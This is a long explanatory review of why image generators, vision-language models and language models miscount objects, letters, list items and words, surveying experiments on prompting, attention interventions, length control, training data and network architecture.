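Of the approximate quantities that Kajić and colleagues tested, zero was the hardest. All twelve models did worse with "no" than with "a few" or "many", and even DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a cake with no candles.

Mazur and colleagues traced a similar failure with prompts such as "a room without a cat". In FLUX.1 [schnell], text features for emptiness were active on the word "without", but the cat was missing from only 9% of the pictures. Amplifying those features raised this to just 13%, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. A prompt has to mention the cat to exclude it, and in this model the mention has far more influence than the exclusion. This specification failure can't come from a weak sense of quantity, because the model only had to leave something out.

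### Can better prompts correct the number?

If a generator can't connect "fifteen" to a quantity, a user might ask for several smaller groups instead. Guo and colleagues tried this and found that it generally didn't improve accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, describing each object separately improved accuracy by only about six percentage points.

Yue and Vance tested the kind of wording that a product's language model might add to a prompt, such as "arranged in three rows of four". With SD3.5-M, no wording produced the right number of objects in more than 6.9% of pictures when the prompt asked for 12, 20 or 30. Generating four pictures and picking the best didn't help much either.

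Wadhwa and colleagues found that grid prompts scored higher than prompts for a scene or a random arrangement, but this doesn't show that asking for a grid works better than a plain prompt. They also gave higher scores to images that came closer to the requested number, while Yue and Vance counted only exact matches. A reworded prompt may still help a model such as Qwen-Image, which responds to larger numbers, but it is unlikely to help much when the number words in the new prompt have no consistent effect.

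### Changing the model's attention

Some researchers try to correct the count by changing how the picture and the prompt interact inside the model. In *CountSteer*, Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 while it made pictures with right and wrong numbers of objects, from one to four. The activity differed on average between the two, so the researchers shifted it towards the average for correct pictures while the model made new ones. Accuracy rose from 50% to 54%.

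With 100 test pictures, that is a difference of four pictures, which could easily be chance. A VLM also did the counting, so some of its errors may have affected the results. Boo and colleagues take the difference between the recordings as a sign that the model is implicitly aware of whether its count is right. But the model gets the count wrong more often when asked for four objects than for one. Unless the two sets contained the same mix of requested numbers, the difference could reflect the number requested.

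Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Numbers Speak* that, in video generators, nouns such as "cat" draw attention to particular regions of the picture, while number words draw weak attention everywhere. They see this as part of the problem, but it may not be. "Three" describes the whole group and has no location of its own, so a generator that counted perfectly might show the same pattern.

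Their method doesn't depend on this interpretation. It has four steps:

1. The generator starts making the video.
2. A program uses the attention patterns to find the region that belongs to each object, and counts the regions.
3. If the number is wrong, the program removes the smallest region or adds a copy of it elsewhere.
4. The generator starts again, while the program strengthens or weakens attention to match the corrected regions.

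On prompts with one to eight objects of each kind, accuracy rose by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The program adds two steps that the generator lacks, checking the set and correcting it, which Le Corre and colleagues also asked children to do.

### Showing the number instead of saying it

The largest improvements come from giving the generator a layout that already contains the right number of objects. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of SD3.5-M's pictures, pasted the requested number of copies into a grid, and mixed the grid with about ten times as much noise. The model then completed the last 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, people found exactly the requested number in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt.

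By a detector's count, the generator drew the exact number of objects more often when the grid contained the object itself (52% of pictures) than when it contained plain ellipses in the right colour (24%).

The researchers also planted a grid with one number of objects and asked for a different number. Three models drew the requested number in at most 3.5% of pictures and kept the planted number in at least half. This comparison favours the grid, because the model starts at a stage when number words have already lost most of their influence. But when the prompt named a different object of similar shape, SD3.5-M repainted most of the grid as the new object in 75% of pictures. The prompt could therefore still change the type of object at a stage when the layout determined the number.

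A program did the counting before the generator started, as with Zhao and colleagues' boxes. The same is true of models that take a list of boxes along with the prompt. Two of these, GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, drew the exact number of objects in 46% and 68% of pictures, respectively, when given the grid as boxes.

A product could use this by having a language model plan the positions before the generator draws. The count would then depend on the language model listing the right number of boxes and the generator filling each one with a single recognisable object. Even with a correct list, InstanceAssemble got nearly a third of the pictures wrong. Yue and Vance's planted grids also lowered picture quality, as measured by an automatic score that predicts which images people prefer.

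## Why do language models miscount text and miss length requests?

Language models also miscount when no picture is involved. For a while, the best-known example was counting the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's when tested on 7,790 words. Strong models now mostly avoid this problem, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it in the past tense.

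### Letters hidden inside tokens

The usual explanation is tokenization, which divides text into tokens before the model receives it. Tokens are made from sequences of letters that often appear together, so "strawberry" might be split into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a code for each token, and the code does not spell out the letters. To count the three r's in "strawberry", the model must have learned that "raw" contains one and "berry" two, and then add them.

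Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, cite experiments in which accuracy at counting letters rose from under 10% to between 90% and 98% when models received words as separate letters and reasoned step by step. The lack of separate letters in the input may well have been part of the problem, but these experiments changed the input and the reasoning method at the same time.

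Other results suggest that counting itself is difficult for models. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy at counting a letter in a word depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all since superseded, and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1", whatever the word was.

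### Odd totals that turn into even ones

Counting whole words avoids the problem of hidden letters. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models the same 1,300 bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to reply with a single number, the count of items in each list. Some lists contained common English words, while others contained rare words, foreign words or random strings such as "7nyh5". All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

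| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Wrong answers that were too low, common words | Most frequent wrong answers, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |
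| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |

Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though eleven random strings take about 49 tokens and eleven common words take about 11. If splitting words into tokens caused the errors, the random strings should have been harder to count. Random strings are also more distinctive than everyday nouns, which may make them easier to keep apart, just as some VLMs count varied shapes better than identical ones. The result therefore rules out the simple explanation that more tokens make counting harder, but not every explanation based on the input.

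The errors also differed between models. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven. It usually answered "12" for eleven items and tended to answer "14" for fifteen. The table compares its accuracy with that of two imaginary people. One estimates the list's length with a coefficient of variation of 0.1, and the other counts but has a 2% chance of skipping each item.

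| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Person estimating | 38% | 35% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Person counting | 82% | 80% | 78% | 77% | 75% | 74% |

Neither person would find eleven items much harder than ten. Someone who counted in twos might get odd totals wrong, but their answers would probably be always too high or always too low. Qwen's answers, however, were too high for eleven and too low for fifteen.

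Llama 3.1 70B seems biased towards answering "11", which would explain why it was right on 19 of 20 lists of eleven rare words but only 6 of 20 lists of ten. It almost always answered too low, which looks more like a person skipping items, but such a person would do slightly better on the shorter lists. A bias towards particular numbers explains both models' errors better than a rough sense of quantity does.

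### A readable total and a repair that doesn't transfer

Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes to read the number of items from each model's activity just before it answered. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe was right and the model wrong on 25% of 520 lists of common words. This sounds like evidence that the model had the right total and failed to report it, but the figure follows from how accurate the probe and the model are separately. The probe was right on 92% of all lists and the model was wrong on 30%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the probe would be right and the model wrong on

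0.92 × 0.30 ≈ 28%

of the lists. For all seven models, the tally was within two percentage points of the figure calculated this way.

The probes' results are more informative on the lists that the model got wrong, where the probes were right 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common total would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. So the model's activity contained information about the true length even when its answer was wrong.

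This information may not be a count, though. Common words are usually one token each, so each added item makes the prompt about one token longer, and the probe may partly be measuring prompt length. The probe for Qwen 2.5 32B also failed on lists longer than those it was trained on. After training on lists of up to ten items, it predicted about ten for every list of 11 to 15 items.

Gemma 2 27B, like Qwen, did better on even totals than on odd ones, but a repair that helped Qwen helped Gemma much less. The researchers traced Qwen's odd-to-even errors partly to the small neural network in one of its late layers. Multiplying that network's output by −0.5, which reverses and halves its effect, corrected about 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's wrong answers for lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, and 25% of the 14B version's. The same method corrected only 5.5% of Gemma's.

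Even in Qwen, this corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. An early trial on eight errors had corrected six in Qwen and looked promising in Gemma too, so a few chosen examples can be misleading. Two models can make the same kind of mistake for different internal reasons.

Telling the models to list the items before giving the total worked far better. With this prompt, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B were right at least 98% of the time, and OLMo 2 was nearly perfect. These models could follow a counting procedure but did not do so when they had to answer immediately. R1-Distill reasoned before answering and still got most lists of common words wrong, so reasoning in general was not enough.

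### Ten apples in a row

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Repeating one word removes any differences between the items. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered "8", Llama 3.2 3B answered "14", and two larger Qwen models answered "10". Newer models have since replaced all five.

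Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" for every list length tested between 8 and 15 apples. It made the same mistake with ten copies of "cat" or "X", but counted ten copies of the digit "1" correctly. Llama 3.2 3B counted the apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, though a rough sense of quantity should not depend on separators.

Venkatesh argues that the models represent the right count but that the neural network in a late layer overwrites it. A probe could recover the number of apples in the prompt almost perfectly after the first layer. But each apple adds one token, so this probe too may have been measuring the prompt's length.

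Changing the late layers gives better evidence, and the results differ between the two Llama models. In the 1B model, the leading candidate before the suspect layer was "12", whether the list had 8 apples or 15. Removing that layer's neural network changed some wrong answers but corrected none. There is little sign that this model was about to give the right answer before that layer.

In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the network's output with its average output for lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11 and 13. These answers are all within one of the correct count, so the late layer had made the answer worse in this model. However, Venkatesh used only one prompt for each condition, and other wordings produced different answers.

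### Counting one item at a time

Listing the items helps with longer texts too. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through a long passage and asked models how many there were. They made twelve comparisons between answering directly and reasoning first, mostly by switching reasoning on and off in the same open model. In 1,000-token passages, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Across all record counts and passage lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

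Shan and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to see what reasoning changes. When the models answer directly, certain attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once. Switching these heads off in Qwen changed its count by an average of 55% of the true number, compared with 4% for randomly chosen heads. So Qwen uses these heads to count, but the information they collect is noisy.

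When the models reason first, they write out the records one after another, and some attention heads attend mainly to the next record at each step. The models' internal activity also shows their progress more clearly. When a simple classifier used this activity to identify which of ten records Qwen had reached, it was right 98% of the time while Qwen was reasoning. The same kind of classifier was right only 46% of the time when Qwen read the passage without reasoning. Further interventions suggest that the model updates an internal counter as it goes, even when it does not number the records.

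This resembles human counting more than estimating, and it should produce a counter's errors. If the model has an independent chance g of missing each record, its chance of getting N records right is

(1 − g)ᴺ

the same as for a person who has that chance of skipping each chair in a hall. Longer passages make each record harder to find, and the misses add up. With reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B always counted five records correctly in passages of 1,000 tokens, but did so only 43% of the time in passages of 20,000.

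### How a model counts down to the end of a sentence

To write a sentence of exactly ten words, a model has to keep track of how much it has written as it chooses each word, and it can't go back and delete one. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how Llama 3.1 70B does this, using prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." Almost all its sentences had the right length when the prompt asked for fewer than 11 words. At 24 words, the median error was still less than four words.

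To find where the model keeps the requested length, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that asked for different lengths but the same final word, such as "telescope". If the prompts asked for 12 and 8 words, for example, they stopped the 12-word sentence just before its eighth word and replaced the activity at the "-word" part of "12-word" with the activity from the 8-word prompt. The model then became much more likely to write "telescope" immediately. This worked between about layer 4 and layer 18, so the model seems to store the requested length at that token and read it for the last time at layer 18.

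Three attention heads in layer 18, which the researchers call countdown heads, respond strongly to that token. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the sentence approaches the requested length, whatever that length is.

An attention head compares two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one. Here the key reflects the target length and the query reflects how much the model has written. In two of the three heads, the vectors are most similar when the current position is close to the target. Earlier research found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to decide where to break a line.

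The model also uses these heads when nobody has stated a length. They become active near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, and near the end of table cells and DNA sequences that follow others of the same length. In an experiment with random strings, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activity at the end of two earlier strings, and the model then predicted that the next string would have the substituted length.

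This is somewhat like a person trying to press a key a given number of times without counting and stopping when the total feels right. But people's errors in that task grow in proportion to the target. If Llama's did too, a median error of three words at a target of 24 would imply an error of more than one word at a target of ten, where it is almost always exact. The countdown seems to be precise over a short range and approximate beyond it.

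### How closely models meet length requests

In 2025, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on requests for between 16 and 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). They measured the deviation d as a share of the requested length, with a minus sign if the text was too short. When the prompt asked for an exact length, the score was

100 × e⁵ᵈ if the text was too short

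100 × e⁻²ᵈ if it was too long

A text that is 10% too short or 25% too long scores about 60. All but three of the models averaged below 60. The best, o3-mini, scored 75.4, with an average deviation of 13%. That is close to the 12% expected of a person whose estimates have a coefficient of variation of 0.15. But the person's percentage error would stay the same at every length, while the models' scores fell sharply on long requests. Some of this drop was unrelated to counting, because models often refused very long requests or stopped early.

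Xie and Lee requested texts of 1 to 1,000 words and counted only exact matches as correct. GPT-4.1 matched the requested length 1.9% of the time, and o4-mini did so 41.6% of the time. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 94.2% when the prompt told it to put a countdown number before each word, and software then removed the numbers. The method could make the writing worse, but it shows that GPT-4.1 could stop at the right word if the count was visible in what it had already written. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in these two studies.

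#### Do models know how much they have written?

A model might miss a requested length because it misjudges the length of its own text. Zhang and colleagues turned the production task into a naming task by asking models to state how many words they had written, and the models were often wrong. GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to state the requested word count even when it had written a different number of words. Subset-knowers make a similar mistake when they hand over three toys and insist that there are five.

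In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models their own summaries and asked how long each one was. The errors grew with the length of the text. The researchers then had a program pause the model after each sentence and insert the current word count. With these counts, the share of Qwen3-8B's 100- to 400-word biographies that came within ten words of the target rose from 9% to 74%. The model could evidently adjust its writing to a target when given a running count, but could not reliably keep that count itself.

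#### Newer models

Strong models now meet loose length requests. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B always stayed within a requested range of 50 to 150 words, while three older models did so less than half the time. But a range this wide doesn't require counting, because someone who aims for 100 words with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 would land inside it more than 99% of the time.

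Exact requests remain harder, especially when the prompt contains other requirements. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, with up to twelve requirements at a time. As requirements were added, performance fell most on those that a model has to track throughout its answer, such as a word count, and hardly fell on requests to include a particular word. The models often narrowly missed the requirements that need tracking, such as by writing 48 words instead of 50. Vasileva takes this as a sign that the models understand the request but fail to keep to it, though a model that estimates length well would also produce many near misses.

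Upper limits are hard to interpret because a model can meet them by writing very little. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models wrote close to the limit when it was between 50 and 200 words. With a limit of 1,000 words, Grok 4 wrote 280 words on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881. Both averages are within the limit, so neither is evidence of an error.

In a test from October 2026, some strong models still exceeded a stated limit. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked models to analyse a set of military planning documents in at most 3,000 words. The table shows some of the results.

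| Model | Average length in words | Texts over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's texts, which lowers its average. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of some of these models.

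GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words when there was no limit. With a limit of 3,000 words, all its texts had between 2,146 and 2,504, so the limit affected how much it wrote. These texts were short enough that even a rough estimate of length would have kept them under the limit.

Imprecise counting does not explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's results well. Random errors around the limit would have left some texts below it, but the shortest had 4,326 words. The prompt also required twelve sections and told the models to be thorough, and most models scored higher when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit. Gemini may have badly underestimated the length of its texts, or the instruction to be thorough may have influenced it more than the limit did. Asking it how many words it had written would help distinguish between these explanations.

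## Are the failures due to training, and would more data fix them?

People who ask whether training causes miscounts often don't separate what the model lacks from why it lacks it. The model may lack a representation of number, a link between quantities and number words, or a counting procedure. The cause may be the training data, the training objective (what training rewards), or the architecture (the fixed layout of the network).

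Training can cause a counting failure whether or not the network represents number internally. Pang and colleagues' small model could not name more than 49 stones because the researchers had never shown it a labelled picture with more. A probe could still find every stone, so the problem was more a missing link to number words than missing information about the stones. Another network might have no usable representation of number at all, and training could be the cause there too.

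The fix most likely to work depends on why the model fails. More labelled pictures might teach a model to connect sixty stones with the word "sixty", but they may do little for a model that confuses identical stones with one another.

### How rare are large numbers?

Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2024), in *Estimating the distribution of numerosity and non-numerical visual magnitudes in natural scenes*, measured how often different numbers of objects appear in MSCOCO and PASCAL, two large collections of everyday photographs. Google's Gemini named the objects in each picture, and a detector then located them. Small numbers were far more common than large ones. The most crowded picture had 61 objects, and only 0.08% had more than 40.

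The counts for individual pictures are rough. On MSCOCO they differed from human labels by 3.76 objects on average, even though the researchers had tuned the detector to match the overall distribution. The counts also include objects of every kind, so a table with two cups and three people around it counts as six. Pictures with twelve of the same thing must therefore be rarer than pictures with twelve objects in total.

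Testolin, Zou and McClelland (2020), in *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks*, had earlier fitted a formula to pictures from PASCAL:

share of pictures with n objects ∝ 1 / (n + 15)^9.5

According to this formula, for every 1,000 pictures with three objects there are about 230 with six, 21 with twelve and fewer than one with 24.

Captions that state a large number correctly are even scarcer. Paiss and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, for captions containing a number word from "two" to "ten". They kept the pictures in which a detector found that many objects. This left more than 158,000 pictures for "two" but only about 100 for "ten", a ratio of nearly 1,600 to 1. The formula for PASCAL gives only about 39 to 1 for pictures with two and ten objects. This comparison is rough,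 because the collections differ and a detector may reject more of the crowded pictures. But the researchers also noticed that captions for more than six objects usually use "a group of" or "many" instead of a number.

Web pictures used to train a model include plenty of groups of ten, but seldom with the word "ten". If this scarcity of number words causes the errors, it should damage the link between words and quantities more than the representation of quantity. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can draw large groups but doesn't connect each large number word to a specific quantity.

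If scarce training data causes the failures, accuracy should also decline gradually instead of dropping sharply after four, and it should be higher for numbers that captions mention often. For example, if captions mention twelve eggs more often than eleven, a model should do better with twelve, whereas a person who estimates would do slightly worse.

Weber's law predicts that accuracy will decline as numbers get larger, so a decline alone doesn't show that the scarcity of large numbers in the training data is the cause. Testolin, Zou and McClelland trained some of their networks on images in which every number from 1 to 32 was equally common, and these networks still followed Weber's law, so large numbers can be harder to judge even when they are not rare.

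### Number sense without number training

A network can learn something about number without labels. Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models*, trained a small network only to encode and then reconstruct 51,200 images, each containing up to 32 rectangles. Afterwards, some units (artificial neurons) in its deepest layer responded to the number of rectangles but hardly at all to their total area.

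The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge from this layer whether an image contained more than 8 rectangles, or more than 16. It was right for 93% of new images. Its errors followed Weber's law, and it was about as precise as an adult. Units in the network's first layer responded to small spots of contrast, and deeper units combined these signals and corrected for the total area, so the network did not need to single out each rectangle. A rough sense of number may therefore not require anything like object files.

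*A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (2020) describes another model that learned without number labels and placed images along a line in order of how many objects they contained. The researchers could estimate the number of objects in other images to within 10% to 15% by using the distance between "zero" and "one" as a unit.

Number is easy to notice in simple images, so Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, tested whether a sense of number could also come from ordinary photographs. They trained a network on 1.2 million photographs to name the main object in each, then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots. In the final layer, 9.6% of the 37,632 units met their criteria for responding to number regardless of the dots' appearance. Each of these units responded most strongly to one number. A small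 second network learned to tell from these units' responses whether two images had the same number of dots, and was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### Units in networks that have learned nothing

These results suggested that learning to recognise objects produces a sense of number. But in 2021 Kim, Jang and colleagues found number-selective units in untrained networks with random weights. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), their university's account of the study, these units could also be used to compare two numbers when total area was a misleading cue. The researchers traced the units to earlier layers, where some units become more active as the number rises and others less active. Random combinations of the two kinds can produce a unit that responds most to a number in between.

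Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, consider such units a statistical mistake. Using the same test as Nasr and colleagues, they found that 12.8% of the units in an untrained network were number-selective, compared with 9.6% in the trained one. When they used more test images, the share in the trained network fell to about 2%, and eventually to zero.

However, the test may have excluded units that do carry information about number. To qualify, a unit had to respond differently to different numbers and show no detectable response to the dots' size, shape or spacing. Only about 1% of units should meet the first requirement by chance. With more images, researchers can detect smaller effects of appearance, so more units fail the second requirement even if they still respond to number. Zhang and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against units that respond only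 to number, but many units may respond to both number and appearance.

The presence of number-selective units can't show that training gave a network its sense of number, since untrained networks have them too. A better question is how much training improves the network's precision. Testolin, Zou and McClelland measured this with the Weber fraction w, which describes how noisy a network's estimates are. The chance that the network judges n objects to be more than a reference number r is

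Φ(ln(n/r) / w)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With well-chosen random weights, w was about 1.6 before training, close to the researchers' estimate of 1.5 for newborn babies. After training, it was between 0.2 and 0.4. An untrained network would correctly judge 16 objects to be more than 8 about 67% of the time, while a trained one with w = 0.3 would do so 99% of the time.

Architecture alone can give a network a crude sensitivity to number, and training makes that sensitivity much more precise. However, the researchers suggest that the untrained networks, whose weights are random, could be responding to area or density, which often vary with number, rather than to number itself.

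Networks trained on images with realistic number frequencies were less precise than those trained on every number equally often. The scarcity of some numbers may be the reason, but the researchers tested all the networks on the kind of images used to train the equal-frequency networks, which gave those networks an advantage.

Training may matter more for photographs than for dots. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports that a trained network represented the number of objects in real scenes differently from an untrained one. The paper suggests that training helps by teaching the network to separate objects from the background.

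None of these networks had to connect a quantity to a word or follow a counting procedure. Their results make it less likely that a large VLM has no sense of quantity, but they don't explain why it answers "ten" for twelve chairs.

### When every picture has the right number

If missing labels were the whole problem, a network should learn to count once every training picture has the correct number. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a network on correctly labelled images of one to six white circles on black. It was almost perfect on new images of the same kind but not on others:

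- **Circles that varied 50% more in size:** it was right at least 96% of the time up to four circles, but 67% for five and 55% for six.
- **Triangles:** it was right 45% of the time overall. When an image had one triangle, it answered "two" 67% of the time.
- **Black circles on white:** it was right 42% of the time.

The network had learned to connect number words with features of white circles that don't carry over to other shapes and colours. Its results for circles of more varied sizes look like subitizing, but it also mistook one triangle for two, which someone who subitizes would not do.

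Zhang and Wu found the same weakness with larger numbers. After training on 9,600 labelled images of 1 to 30 objects, their network was right 95.6% of the time on similar images, but only 64.2% when the objects varied 50% more in size.

Wu and colleagues blame the learning method, not the network's ability to compute number, because they could build a network that recognises small numbers by designing parts of it by hand. When they retrained the original network on the outlines of objects instead of the objects themselves, it was right 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the number. But the new images also included many more shapes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the outlines rather than the greater variety.

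These experiments show that a correct label for every picture is not enough. They don't prove that more varied data would fail, because the networks learned from a narrow set of artificial images, whereas a VLM's training data can include millions of photographs of objects in many shapes and colours.

### Separating what from where

Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, tried a different architecture. In the brains of people and other primates, partly separate pathways process what an object is and where it is. Their network imitates this:

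1. It views the picture through a series of glimpses, each sharpest at its centre.
2. One part of the network processes what is in the glimpse, while a separate input gives the glimpse's coordinates.
3. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, combines the two.
4. A later layer produces a map of where the items are, and the final step reads the number from the map.

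The coordinates are especially useful when the objects are identical. Three glimpses of a letter B could come from three Bs, or from two if the network looked at the first one again, and the network can distinguish these cases only by position.

The researchers trained the network to count one to five copies of B, C, D or E. They then tested it on F, G, H and J, at brightness levels it had not seen. In a harder version, it also had to ignore any As in the picture. The table gives the accuracy on unfamiliar letters, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

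| Network | No letters to ignore | Some letters to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 63% | 26% |
| Ordinary image network, also trained to map the items | 91% | 34% |
| What-and-where network | 97% | 96% |
| What-and-where network, not trained to map the items | 85% | 94% |
| What-and-where network without coordinates | 48% | 53% |
| What-and-where network without the glimpses' contents | 80% | 42% |

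When there was nothing to ignore, training the ordinary network to map the items closed most of the gap between it and the network with separate inputs. A better training objective could therefore provide much of the benefit of a better architecture. When the network had to ignore some letters, mapping helped little, and most of the improvement came from the separate inputs.

Even the what-and-where network needed the right training. For the harder task, the researchers first trained one part of the network to distinguish the letters it should count from those it should ignore. Without this step, the network's accuracy on unfamiliar letters fell to 43%.

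Thompson and colleagues' network could count unfamiliar objects, but they trained and tested it on the same five numbers. They leave natural images for future work and say the model is not designed to estimate tens or hundreds of items, so it is unclear whether the same architecture would help with twelve chairs in a photograph.

### Teaching CLIP to count to ten

Paiss and colleagues kept the architecture of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, but changed both its training data and its objective. CLIP has separate encoders for pictures and text, and many image generators have used its text encoder to process prompts.

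Ordinary training gives CLIP little reason to learn numbers. It has to match each picture with its own caption among many others, and a caption about dogs usually stands out because of the word "dogs", whether it says three or six. The researchers therefore added pairs of captions that differ only in the number. For a picture of three dogs, one caption might say "three dogs" and the other "six dogs". The extra objective is to minimise

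loss = −log [ e^(i·t) / (e^(i·t) + e^(i·t′)) ]

where i is the picture's vector, t is the vector of the correct caption and t′ is the vector of the caption with the wrong number. The product i·t is larger when the picture and caption match better. The loss is therefore low only if the picture matches "three dogs" better than "six dogs", and the number is the only thing that can make the difference.

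The researchers tested CLIP on 540 web pictures of two to ten objects, with nine possible captions for each, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 32% |
| More training on general captions | 33% |
| Number captions checked against the picture, ordinary objective | 44% |
| Unchecked number captions, counting objective | 50% |
| Checked number captions, counting objective | 76% |

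Adding general training data barely helped. Captions with accurate numbers and a training objective that depended on the number each improved accuracy, and using both worked best. In this case, the original model failed largely because of its training, but the amount of data was only part of the reason.

The improvement carried over to new pictures and to generating images. When the researchers trained versions of Imagen, Google's diffusion model, with each text encoder, the share of pictures with the requested number of objects rose from 20% to 50% for requests of two to ten. They did not test larger numbers because they had too little data. Many of their pictures with higher counts were simple, flat collections of objects, such as sets of icons, so the gain may be smaller for real scenes.

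*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* also suggests how much ordinary web data a model would need to learn large numbers. For each number from two to six, the researchers used about 37,000 checked pictures. LAION-400M contained only about 100 for "ten", so collecting 37,000 at that rate would take roughly 150 billion captioned pictures. "Twenty" would presumably take far more. Developers who want examples of large numbers need to search for them specifically or make their own.

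*CountCLIP* (2024) repeated the experiment on a small scale, with 2,000 counting pictures instead of 200,000. Accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 28.9% at best. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because the model was also trained on just 5 pictures at a time instead of 32,768. But it suggests that the new objective doesn't help much without enough data and computing power.

### Do the gains extend to larger numbers?

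A model can learn every number in its training data and still fail on the next one, as Pang and colleagues' model did after 49 stones. Training it on labelled pictures of 50 to 99 stones would probably have extended its range, but that range would still have had an upper limit.

Training a model to follow a procedure can extend the range it can count, even without examples of larger numbers. Haputhanthri and colleagues' pointing model could count past the largest number in its training, while the version that answered immediately could not. Both were trained on the same range of numbers.

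Pointing was less successful with new kinds of pictures. Haputhanthri and colleagues' model did poorly on photographs, although *Getting to the Point* reports gains on real images. Liu and Lee's training on computer-generated cup games likewise did not carry over to real ones. A model can extend a procedure to larger numbers only if it can recognise and locate each object, which may require training on more varied pictures.

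Image generators have not gained as much from extra examples. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Yue and Vance, further training did not teach them to draw the exact number of objects when that number was large, though the training was limited. A diffusion model has no obvious way to point to one object after another as it draws, so its architecture may be a larger obstacle than a lack of data.

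### Is it the data or the architecture?

There is good evidence that VLMs can learn to count much better without a new architecture. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, further training greatly improved a model's counts of coloured blocks, with the vision encoder unchanged. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whatever its developers changed, can count far beyond the numbers that web captions usually state.

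The argument that architecture causes the failures is stronger when a model has to answer immediately, because it must then do all the counting in a fixed number of layers. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasoned at length before it answered, so its success doesn't show that more data would let a model count 150 dots at a glance, which people can't do either.

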